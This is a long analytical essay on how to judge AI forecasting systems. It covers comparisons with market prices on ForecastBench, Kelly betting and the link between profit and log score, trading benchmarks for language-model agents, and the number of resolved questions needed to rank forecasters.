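Dominus also calculated what an entrant would score by submitting the market price unchanged. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty using the market price on the day forecasts are due, so an entrant who submitted that price would have an adjusted score of zero. With the August 2026 constant of 0.0769, that gives a Brier Index of about 72.3.

The price in the prompt is older and slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer price had 0.0767. Adding the difference to the constant gives an Index of 70.93 for repeating the price in the prompt.

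Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below that line. The baseline models that received the price were also below it, so they would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Alur and colleagues found the same pattern in the original 2024 study, where the price alone scored 0.096 on market questions, better than the best overall model's 0.109.

The superforecasters were 4.7 points above the line in August, and Cassi's system was 5.7 points above it. Dominus repeatedly resampled the questions for each of 527 entries to see which gaps could be luck. He then applied a correction for multiple tests that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After that, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

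Dominus presents this as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the adjusted scores he tested subtract the error of the newer price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would score about 0.0076 worse than the newer price. Some of the 442 may therefore have been no worse than the price they were shown, and Cassi and the superforecasters probably beat that price by more than the test suggests.

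Before the correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi's lead over the market and 0.017 for the superforecasters' lead. With 527 tests, the best result would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before his analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench's designers chose as the human standard before they knew any results. It is less convincing for Cassi, whose system the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out only after seeing it do well on these same market questions.

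Dominus is pseudonymous, but he published his code and used public data, and some of his figures can be compared with other people's. Alur and colleagues scored 76 market questions from the same 2024 round and got 0.074 for the superforecasters and 0.096 for the market (p = 0.07). This supports the size of the human lead, but it isn't a second experiment because both analyses use the same forecasts.

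### Measuring what a forecast adds

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that traders have missed. Subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's can't reveal this. Vaticinus Research (2026), a private group that builds forecasting systems, explains in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that when all forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In the July 2024 round, the price was more accurate than all 130 model set-ups. Ranking them by "edge over the market" would have put first a version of GPT-4o that had the price in its prompt and added essentially nothing to it.

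A better method is to mix the forecast with the price and see whether the mixture beats the price alone. Suppose the forecast gets a weight of w and the price gets 1 − w. The weight that produces the lowest Brier score is

w = ½ + (price's Brier score − forecast's Brier score) / 2D,

where D is the average squared difference between the forecast and the price. The mixture's Brier score is then lower than the price's by w²D. If a forecaster takes the price and changes it at random, the forecast's expected Brier score is worse by D, so w is zero. A forecaster who is as accurate as the market but often disagrees with it gets a weight of one half, and the mixture beats both.

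Alur and colleagues estimated these weights for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. On the 1,610 questions where the system had scored worse than the market, all from markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, the best mixture still gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47). That mixture scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone. By the formula above, the system's forecast and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the system was not simply copying the price.

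This is the best evidence that an AI system can add something to a market price, but it has two weaknesses. The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets, each used at five dates, so there were at most 322 separate outcomes. The test was also a backtest, and a leaked answer would look exactly like information the market lacked.

When the AIA Forecaster's forecasts were blended with the market price on the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the forecaster got a weight of 0.87, and the blend scored slightly worse than the forecaster alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts. But the version they used, which scored 0.075, appears to have already had access to the price. The system scored 0.085 without that access.

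### Do newer models add more?

Vaticinus fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. It measures the information the forecast adds as the improvement in average log score from the first model to the second.

Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 forecasts, language models improved the log score by an average of 0.0012, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability given to the actual outcome by 1.001. Superforecasters improved it by 0.091, equivalent to multiplying that probability by about 1.1. The models of 2026 improved the score no more than those of 2024.

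Vaticinus's results deserve some caution because it competes in the same field and its paper is a preprint. Its finding about models is the stronger part, because it uses public data and agrees with Dominus's finding that most entries would have done better by repeating the price. But most of these models answered a standard prompt without doing their own research. Systems from outside teams, many of which search the web, added 0.0040, although almost all of that came from one round.

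The human figure is much less certain because it depends on 23 superforecasters and 56 questions from one round. Adding a second predictor, even a random one, always improves the fit to past data, and this false improvement is larger when there are fewer questions. Vaticinus subtracts an estimate of the false improvement from both groups' results. It also checked the models' 2024 result on held-back questions, but the superforecasters had answered too few questions for that check. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.087 more than the models, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

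The choice of price may also have helped the superforecasters. Vaticinus gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those 56 questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 from the same round, probably because Vaticinus used the older price. If so, the superforecasters had up to ten days of news that came out after that price was set, which the market had also absorbed by the time forecasts were due. The superforecasters may also have corrected known biases in prices, such as traders' tendency to pay too much for long shots, without knowing anything new about the events.

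A model's forecasts can improve without adding any information to the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that models not given market prices were improving on market questions by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the leaderboard where models receive prices. The models without prices may be getting better at working out what the price already reflects. That would be progress in judgement, but of little use to someone who can see the price.

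### The Financial Times test

The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. According to a July 2026 summary by Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, the AI system did about as well as the market in a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on the model's training cutoff.

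The system's explanations suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named two, Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities. The Financial Times concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

The two trackers may not have been separate evidence. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* claims that Polymarket followed CME prices before another Fed meeting. If Polymarket usually does this, a system that treats agreement between the two as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

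The explanations are good evidence that the system relied on prices, but the scores are weak evidence about its judgement. The Fed normally makes eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the backtest covered at most about 14. It is also hard to improve on prices when traders already expect the right decision. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely was correct at every Fed meeting studied. The only decision that other forecasters got wrong was the half-point cut of September 2024. The Financial Times backtest began with the next meeting, so it left out that cut, which had separated good forecasts from poor ones.

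Superforecasters seem to have beaten this market. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the Financial Times found them 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024–2025. Good Judgment thinks they do well partly because they don't overreact to news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards no further rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company chose this example itself, but it does show that a system that takes its forecast from the market will share the market's mistakes.

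### When is a copied price good enough?

Good forecasters use market prices too. The superforecasters saw a price for all 90 market questions in the 2024 exercise, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Ignoring the price would discard good evidence. A company that wants to know the chance of a tariff increase next month may not care whether the estimate comes from original research or Polymarket.

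This is a good defence if an active market exists and the user only needs its probability. But anyone can look up the price for free, so a paid forecast that repeats it offers little beyond convenience. For someone who already has the price, the useful measure is how much combining it with the forecast improves on the price alone. Copying can even do harm, because a ministry that treats the AI forecast and the market price as independent opinions will be more confident than it should be when they agree.

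The defence fails when a question has no market. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A health ministry that wants to know whether a pay dispute will close hospitals in one region is unlikely to find a market price. If a system earned its record by copying prices, that record is almost no evidence of how well it would answer the ministry's question. Alur and colleagues similarly warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability that matter where no prices exist.

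Organisers can test a system's own judgement by withholding the market price, but they also have to stop the system from finding it. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to look up prediction markets without being told to. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites in the test where the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085, still better than the price alone, at 0.096. This suggests that a system with good research tools can do well without copying, but the test was a backtest on only 76 questions, and news articles could still have quoted market odds.

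Even a perfect version of this test would use questions that had attracted a market. These questions tend to interest many people and get more news coverage, so a system has more to read about them. The ministry's regional pay dispute might appear only in a local newspaper, so the same system could do considerably worse on it.

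## Does profit on prediction markets measure forecasting skill?

A forecaster who knows something the market price doesn't reflect should be able to profit from it. Developers of AI forecasting systems have told journalists about large trading gains, and researchers have tested language models by giving them trading accounts.

A trader who thinks an event has probability p and pays m for a contract worth $1 if it happens expects a profit of p − m. If p is below m, the trader can buy the opposite contract for about 1 − m and expect a profit of m − p. The actual average profit depends on the event's true chance, not on p. If every bet has the same stake, the forecast determines only which side the trader buys.

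The worse of two forecasters can make more money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the truth and has a better expected Brier score (0.26 against 0.33), but buys No and loses an average of 10 cents per contract. The second is badly overconfident, but buys Yes and gains an average of 10 cents.

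### When profit equals the log score

The ranking changes if traders stake more when they are more confident. Under the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, a trader whose p is above m stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money on Yes. If p is correct, this makes their money grow fastest in the long run.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show what happens to the trader's wealth. Someone who starts with $1 and stakes f buys f/m contracts. If the event happens, they have 1 − f + f/m, which simplifies to p/m. If it does not happen, they have 1 − f, or (1 − p)/(1 − m). A trader who buys No because p is below m ends up with the same two amounts. Each bet therefore multiplies wealth by the probability the trader gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. Taking logarithms and adding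 up the bets gives

ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = trader's total log score − market's total log score.

For example, a trader with $900 believes that an event has a 60% chance, and the contract costs 40 cents. The Kelly stake is 0.2/0.6, or a third of the trader's money, so the trader spends $300 on 750 contracts. If the event happens, the trader ends up with $1,350, which is 0.6/0.4 times the original sum. If it doesn't, the trader has $600, or 0.4/0.6 times the original sum. If the true chance is 60%, wealth grows by a geometric average of about 8% per bet over repeated bets like this.

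The Kelly rule also ranks the two forecasters in the earlier example correctly. The one who said 90% would stake 80% of their money each time and lose, on a geometric average, about a quarter of their money per bet. The one who said 45% would lose about 2.5% per bet.

Many traders stake only part of the Kelly amount because they don't fully trust their own estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a share λ of the Kelly amount has the same effect as staking the full amount with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the trader's forecast and m is the market price. With half the Kelly stake, the trader in the $900 example would bet as if the chance were 50%, midway between the forecast and the price.

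### Fees, spreads and thin order books

This link between wealth and the log score holds only if trading is free and the trader can buy any amount at the quoted price. In practice, traders pay more to buy a contract than they get for selling it. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap, the spread, is often 2 to 5 cents.

Suppose the 40-cent contract costs 42 cents to buy and the exchange charges a fee of 1 cent. Growth falls from about 8% to 6% per bet, and someone who puts the chance at 42% no longer has a reason to trade. Large orders cost more per contract. If sellers offer only 100 contracts at 42 cents and the next 600 at 48, 700 contracts cost an average of about 47 cents each, and the expected profit per contract before fees falls from 18 cents to 13.

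These costs can cancel out a real but small forecasting advantage. Vaticinus estimates that language models add 0.0012 to the market's log score. That improvement would increase a Kelly trader's wealth by about 0.12% per bet. On a 40-cent contract, an advantage of about 2.4 cents would produce that much growth, which is less than the 3 cents of costs in this example.

Trading costs also reduce profit more for agents that trade often. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays real order books and includes fees. In its tests, an agent running the small model GPT-4.1-nano lost more money than one that traded at random, mainly because the random agent traded less.

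### What a trading record adds, and what it mixes in

A trading record has some advantages over a tournament score. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and they gain nothing by repeating the price. The market price is also hard to beat. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that beat three leading systems on a backtest of ForecastBench questions, but its lead over the market price on 200 market questions was small enough to be due to chance. The agent also had the price in its prompt. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the leading models only about matched the market on FABench.

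Traders can also choose their questions, which tests whether they recognise when their own forecast is better than the market's. But traders who bet on different events are hard to compare, and profit doesn't measure how well a trader would have forecast the questions they avoided.

Traders can profit on prediction markets without forecasting skill. A bot that reads a court ruling seconds after publication can buy before the price moves, even if it could not have predicted the ruling. An official who knows that a minister will resign on Friday can trade on that inside information. Traders can also buy a contract and sell it at a profit before the outcome is known. Zhang and colleagues told their models about this strategy, and the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early.

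Traders can also profit by reading a contract's rules closely. In March 2026, a trading agent called Raven-Agent considered a Polymarket contract on whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. The market price implied a 65% chance, and the agent estimated 18%. The largest adjustment in its reasoning, 20 percentage points, was for the rule that only the exchange's official settlement price would count, not the highest price during the day. Reading the criteria carefully is a different skill from understanding the oil market. According to Alexander, a common hazard of these markets is traders who exploit criteria that don't match the ordinary meaning of a question.

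### Six models with $10,000 each

For Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes without human approval. They all chose from the same 29 series of contracts, and each could put at most 15% of its account into one market.

All six lost money. The win rate in the table is the share of positions held until the outcome that made a profit.

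| Model | Win rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −30.8% |

The result depended heavily on when the test ended. Grok 4.20 peaked at a 15.5% gain on 6 February, after 17 days of correct calls on weather and financial markets. A report published then could have presented it as a successful trader. Five days later it lost 9% in about five hours, when several related bets went wrong together.

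The models also traded on Polymarket with real money for the last four weeks, choosing their own markets. They lost 1.1% on average, an average that includes one model that never traded. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which imply an average loss of about 11% between 14 February and 9 March. The difference between the platforms is probably real but smaller than they report.

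These results are limited evidence about what AI systems can do now. The models had simple tools and no separate software to control their stakes, and several now have successors. Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days in March, and their Polymarket returns ranged from −10% to +6%. Three days is too short to judge them. Their simulated orders also always went through, while the exchange often rejected real orders because nobody would take the other side.

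### A dollar on every market

In their benchmark, Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues did not let models choose how much to bet. They gave each model the same news and Kalshi prices, asked for probabilities, and calculated what it would have earned by betting $1 on every market. Each bet went on the side whose price was lower relative to the model's forecast. The test covered 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The table shows the five models they discuss in most detail.

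| Forecaster | Brier score | Returned per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 94.3 cents |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 86.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 90.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 88.3 cents |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 80.5 cents |
| Market price | 0.187 | 89.9 cents |

None of the five broke even. In Yang and colleagues' figures, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 earned more than the market baseline, and the uncertainty intervals for both overlap with the baseline's. The paper nevertheless says that leading models consistently earned more than the baseline.

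Betting the same amount on every market also makes the returns noisy. A dollar buys 50 contracts at 2 cents but only about one at 98 cents, so a few winning bets on unlikely events can dominate the average return.

### The same forecasts with five betting rules

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that stakes matter. It calculates what five betting rules would have earned from the forecasts that Raven-Agent, the team's own system, made while trading on Polymarket. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on FABench.

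| Betting rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that showed an advantage over the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with more money on larger advantages | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on advantages above five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed the agent's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same trades, with a quarter of the Kelly stake, subject to limits | 42 | +15.9% |

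The same forecasts produced returns ranging from a loss of more than half the money to a substantial gain. Betting more when the apparent advantage was larger did so badly because some of the largest apparent advantages were the agent's worst mistakes. A forecast far from the price may reflect something the market missed, but it often reflects an oversight by the forecaster. The risk checks removed 16 trades, including those with outdated prices or low confidence.

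The forecasts were poor. Their Brier score on resolved trades was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, and it was still 0.258 after the risk checks. The best rule made money anyway, which shows how loosely profit and accuracy can be connected, though luck may also have helped.

The researchers designed the winning rule and tested it on the agent's own past trades, some of which had not yet resolved and were valued at current prices. Their 95% interval for its return, 3.8% to 30.0%, treats the trades as independent, but bets on oil and on Middle Eastern politics can easily win or lose together. When they added 90 trades from an earlier period and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. The study is therefore better evidence that the size of the stakes affects returns than that Raven-Agent can make a profit.

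### Do accuracy and profit produce the same ranking?

If everyone bet by the Kelly rule on the same questions, one at a time and without costs, the most profitable trader would also have the best log score. Real contests meet none of these conditions, and their rankings by profit and by log score only partly agree.

In Prophet Arena, the most accurate of the five models made the smallest loss and the least accurate made the largest. But Grok 4 ranked second in accuracy and fourth in returns. The intervals around the returns are wide, so the order of the middle three could be due to chance.

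In Prediction Arena, GLM-4.7 had the fourth-best win rate but lost the least money. The other five models were in the same order on both measures. The mismatch was larger on Polymarket, where Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled positions and lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. But a win rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Someone who buys contracts at 20 cents makes a good profit by winning 30% of the time, while someone who buys at 90 cents loses money even when winning 80% of the time.

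Training a model to be more accurate can reduce its profits. According to *Beyond Forecasting*, Jang, Kim and Zhang trained trading agents to predict the right outcome more often in *The Losing Winner* (2025), and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%. In *PolyBench* (2026), Cheng, Liu and Long tested seven language models on 38,666 Polymarket markets, using order-book data. Most of the models lost money once the simulation included realistic trading conditions. With that many markets, a shortage of questions is unlikely to be the main reason for the losses.

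### $35 into $1.94 million

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, started trading on Kalshi with $35 and had $1.94 million seven months later. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that he used AI tools to make the money.

His money grew about 55,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks. To match that growth, a Kelly trader with the advantage in the $900 example would need about 135 bets, each placed after the last one had paid out. That many bets could fit into seven months because many Kalshi contracts pay out within a day.

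Luck could produce such a result, but skill of some kind is the more likely explanation. If every price were fair and trading were free, no strategy could give a trader more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket, according to The Straits Times, and if a million people tried, up to about 18 could be expected to succeed without any skill. Journalists would hear about those 18. But very few people keep reinvesting nearly everything they win, and far fewer do it with AI forecasts. If 100 developers did so, the chance that even one would succeed by luck would be at most about 1 in 550.

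An AI system could profit on prediction markets without forecasting any single event better than a careful human. Alexander points out that a good human trader may spend hours finding a mispriced market and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can search and bet on hundreds of markets a week, so it could make a fortune from obvious mistakes that no person had found time to exploit.

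Preseen's results in the Metaculus Cup don't settle the question. Its system placed third in spring, but Alexander found it in about 40th place partway through the summer season, and luck could explain much of the difference.

Summer told Alexander that he could not repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and competitors with similar systems were now after the rest. A return on $35 is therefore weak evidence of what the same forecasts would earn on a large investment. Profits can also disappear without any loss of skill. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a market in which everyone bets by the Kelly rule, so the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. As accurate traders get richer, the price moves towards their forecasts and they have less to gain.

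FutureSearch started with much more money and earned a much smaller return. According to Hindustan Times, its Kalshi portfolio started at $100,000 and grew by 6% between June and September. If the company had made 100 independent bets of $1,000 on contracts fairly priced at 50 cents, it would have gained at least 6% about 31% of the time. The same return from thousands of smaller bets would be much stronger evidence of skill, so the 6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many bets the company made.

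Both companies sell forecasts and benefit from publicity about their trading. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told The Straits Times that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. Prediction Arena avoids the problem of hearing mainly from winners because Zhang and colleagues chose the six models before trading started and reported every result.

### Profits from which questions?

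These reports don't break down either fortune by topic, so the money could have come from elections, football or the temperature in Miami. Prediction markets offer many bets on sports and weather. Of the Kalshi events that Yang and colleagues collected, 76% were about sports and only 7% about politics.

Weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of settled positions in Prediction Arena, depending on the model, even though Zhang and colleagues had included five political series, two of them about what Donald Trump would say. Claude Opus 4.5 had the widest range of settled bets, but only 15 were about politics, and it won eight of them. Fifteen bets are far too few to show whether it was better at forecasting politics than the market.

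A developer could provide better evidence by publishing every forecast and trade, with its time, price, stake and topic. Readers could then use the log score, which ignores stake size, to compare the forecasts with market prices on political questions alone. Alexander guesses that the best bots are slightly ahead of the best human forecasters in finance and slightly behind them in everything else. If he is right, a trader could make millions with an AI system whose political forecasts were still worse than a good human forecaster's.

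## How many resolved questions does it take to rank two forecasters?

In spring 2026, a team of ten bots finished 1.25 points per question behind Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, a gap too small to distinguish from luck on 99 questions. Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of that size. That number depends on the size of the gap and on how much the scores vary from question to question. Readers can calculate this variation from the published interval.

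### From an interval to a sample size

Metaculus reported a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.984 standard errors each way. (The standard error is the typical error in an average that comes from using a limited number of questions.) One standard error is therefore 3.62/1.984, or 1.825 points. It also equals the standard deviation of the scores on single questions divided by the square root of the number of questions, so

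standard deviation = 1.825 × √99 = 18.16.

The score on a single question was typically about 18 points away from the average, more than 14 times the gap between the teams.

Researchers often plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all results will fall short. If it is 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% will pass. The true gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

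n = (2.8 × 18.16 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650.

The Pros answer about 100 questions a season, so at three seasons a year, collecting enough questions would take more than five years. The bots would change long before then. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points is only about 10%. A contest of that size can reliably detect a gap of about five points, meaning one team gives the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the other.

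A larger gap takes far fewer questions to detect. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter of 2025 for Metaculus, found the bots 17.7 points behind on 96 questions. Scores varied more then, with a standard deviation of about 53, but the same formula still gives only about 70 questions. By spring 2026 the standard deviation was about a third as large, but the gap had shrunk further, to a fourteenth of its earlier size.

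Halving the gap between two forecasters' scores quadruples the number of questions needed to rank them. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes a backtest in which nine AI agents answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The company, which sells AI forecasts, found significant differences in 22 of the 36 possible pairs. Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead, but the next four agents were within 0.004 of each other in Brier score, too close for the test to rank. The human tournament that produced the first superforecasters resolved only about 500 questions in four years.

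FutureSearch also ranks agents by how well their forecasts fit together, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. Suppose an agent gives Russia an 8% chance of invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of invading Austria. Both forecasts could be mathematically correct, but together they imply an implausible 88% chance that Austria would be invaded if any of these countries were. FutureSearch had a model correct inconsistencies like this and measured how much each agent's forecasts changed. Agents whose forecasts changed less were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.85), and this measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents. But nine agents are too few to establish the method, and a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would need no corrections.

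One extreme result can also outweigh many ordinary ones. During a 2024 tournament, one of Metaculus's own bots gave a 1% chance to "Rockstar" winning a music award, while the median bot gave 62%. "Rockstar" won, and the bot scored −383. Over 99 questions, one such score lowers the average by almost four points, three times the gap between the teams in spring 2026. The same bot ranked 40th among bots but first in the ranking of bots against Pros, which left out this question because the Pros had not forecast it.

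### One war can settle many questions

The calculation above treats every question as separate evidence. But a forecaster who correctly expected a long war in Iran in 2026 could have done well on questions about oil prices, petrol prices and shipping for the same reason. Metaculus gives the example of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox before 2025. If the disease spread widely, many would resolve Yes.

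If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 questions and a correlation of 0.05, this is 100/5.95, or about 17. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 in this case. The organiser needs questions about unrelated events.

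In a comparison of two forecasters, ρ is the correlation between their score differences on different questions. If both expected a long war, a sudden ceasefire would worsen both scores by about the same amount and barely change the gap. But if they disagreed about the war, its outcome could decide which of them scored better on a dozen questions at once.

The Pros' spring questions covered a wide range of topics, so the average correlation may have been well below 0.05. But even a correlation of 0.01 would halve the effective sample to 50 questions and widen the interval from ±3.6 points to about ±5.1.

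Metaculus gives related questions less weight in its bot rankings. Each question in a group of N logically related ones counts for log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) of a question. Three questions about the same quantity count for half a question each, or 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count for about six in total. When Metaculus tried weighting on its 2024 leaderboard, one bot rose from 13th to 6th because three of its bad scores were on questions about geomagnetic storms. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are partly subjective. It gave all 99 of the Pros' questions in spring 2026 full weight, so the published interval does not account for correlation between questions.

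### Fifty questions and hundreds of entrants

Alexander says every forecasting competition involves "a heavy dose of luck". The spring bot tournament gives a rough idea of how much luck affects a cup of about 50 questions. The winning bot's interval implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points across questions, so the standard error of its average over 50 questions would be 32/√50, or about 4.5 points.

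Suppose a cup has 50 serious entrants, close to the 54 regular forecasters *AI forecasting in 2026* counted in the spring Metaculus Cup. One entrant is truly five points better than the other 49, who are equally good. If luck affects everyone's average by 4.5 points, the best entrant wins only about 15% of the time. Five points is a large advantage, since the averages of the top ten bots in the spring tournament were all within six points.

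A single question can also change an entrant's rank. In an early 2025 Metaculus cup with 42 questions and 617 participants, a bot running OpenAI's o1 rose from 34th to 25th after Metaculus scored one question. Wilson and Bash report that the question was about the bot's own ranking.

### Why prizes for rank reward overconfidence

As Sempere and Lawsen warned, prizes for the top places encourage forecasters to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters and one event, where the better score wins. The first forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Saying 95% raises her expected chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins if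 the event happens.

The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, but quadruples her chance of the prize.

Real competitors do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

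Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. They therefore propose a lottery. For a single question with n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n,

where the score is one minus the Brier score. Each entrant's chance of winning rises in proportion to their score, so they do best by stating the probability they believe. In the example, the forecaster would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she said 80%, and 49.4% if she said 95%.

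The drawback is that the less accurate forecaster wins almost half the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest running a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate entrant is almost certain to win if there are enough independent questions, but the number needed can be large. If two forecasters differed by 0.02 in Brier score, as GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters did on ForecastBench in October 2025, the better one would win 51% of the lotteries on average. It would need almost 1,800 questions for an 80% chance of the prize.

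This version also guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if news about one event doesn't change forecasters' views of the others, which is unlikely when several questions concern the same war. Neither version works with the log score, because it has no lower limit. An organiser could avoid these problems by paying everyone according to their score, but Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay.

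### Do early rankings last?

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April only one was. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, attributes the early result to noise in a small sample.

Some reversals are to be expected. When several systems are about equally accurate, those that start above the line are more likely to have been lucky, so their scores tend to fall as more questions resolve. The preliminary board also covers only about ten days, and one fall in share prices in that time could settle many questions about stocks.

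The Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis suggests that early results are robust, but its announcement gives no figures from the analysis. In July it expected many of the systems then ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard to stay ahead on dataset questions. Bastani and colleagues described a more cautious approach for the main leaderboard, with a 50-day wait.

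The Institute could be right about the leaderboard as a whole even though three DeepMind models fell below the line. Weak models will probably stay below strong ones, while systems with similar scores often swap ranks. Claims of parity with superforecasters concern systems that score close to them, so a high correlation between early and later rankings would do little to support those claims. It would be more useful to know how often systems that start above the superforecasters stay there.

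### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

The spring contest had only a 10% chance of finding a significant difference if the Pros were truly better by 1.25 points. Metaculus warns readers not to treat the result as a tie.

Researchers who want to show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes use an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter to a user. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval is inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

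For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. The result would pass with a margin of five points but fail with four. Choosing five points now would prove little, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that passes.

In summer the teams were 0.26 points apart, but the 90% interval runs from about −5.5 to 5.0, so the result would fail an equivalence test even with a margin of five points. Summer's result is weaker evidence of equality than spring's, despite the smaller gap. With a margin of two points and scores that vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing the test, even if the teams were exactly equal.

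An equivalence test on ForecastBench would also need a margin chosen in advance. The confidence interval would have to allow for errors in comparing questions from 2024 with those from 2026, and for the small number of resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, which Dominus puts at 57.

A buyer may only need to know that a cheap AI system is not much worse than people, and the lower end of the interval is enough to judge that. In spring, the data were consistent with the bots being up to about 4.3 points worse, which the buyer could weigh against the savings.

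### Which results support a claim of superiority?

A contest shows that one forecaster is better than another only if luck is unlikely to explain the gap in their scores. The evidence is strongest when both forecasters answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes, and when the organisers chose the comparison and scoring method in advance. Metaculus warns that once the results are known, people can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer.

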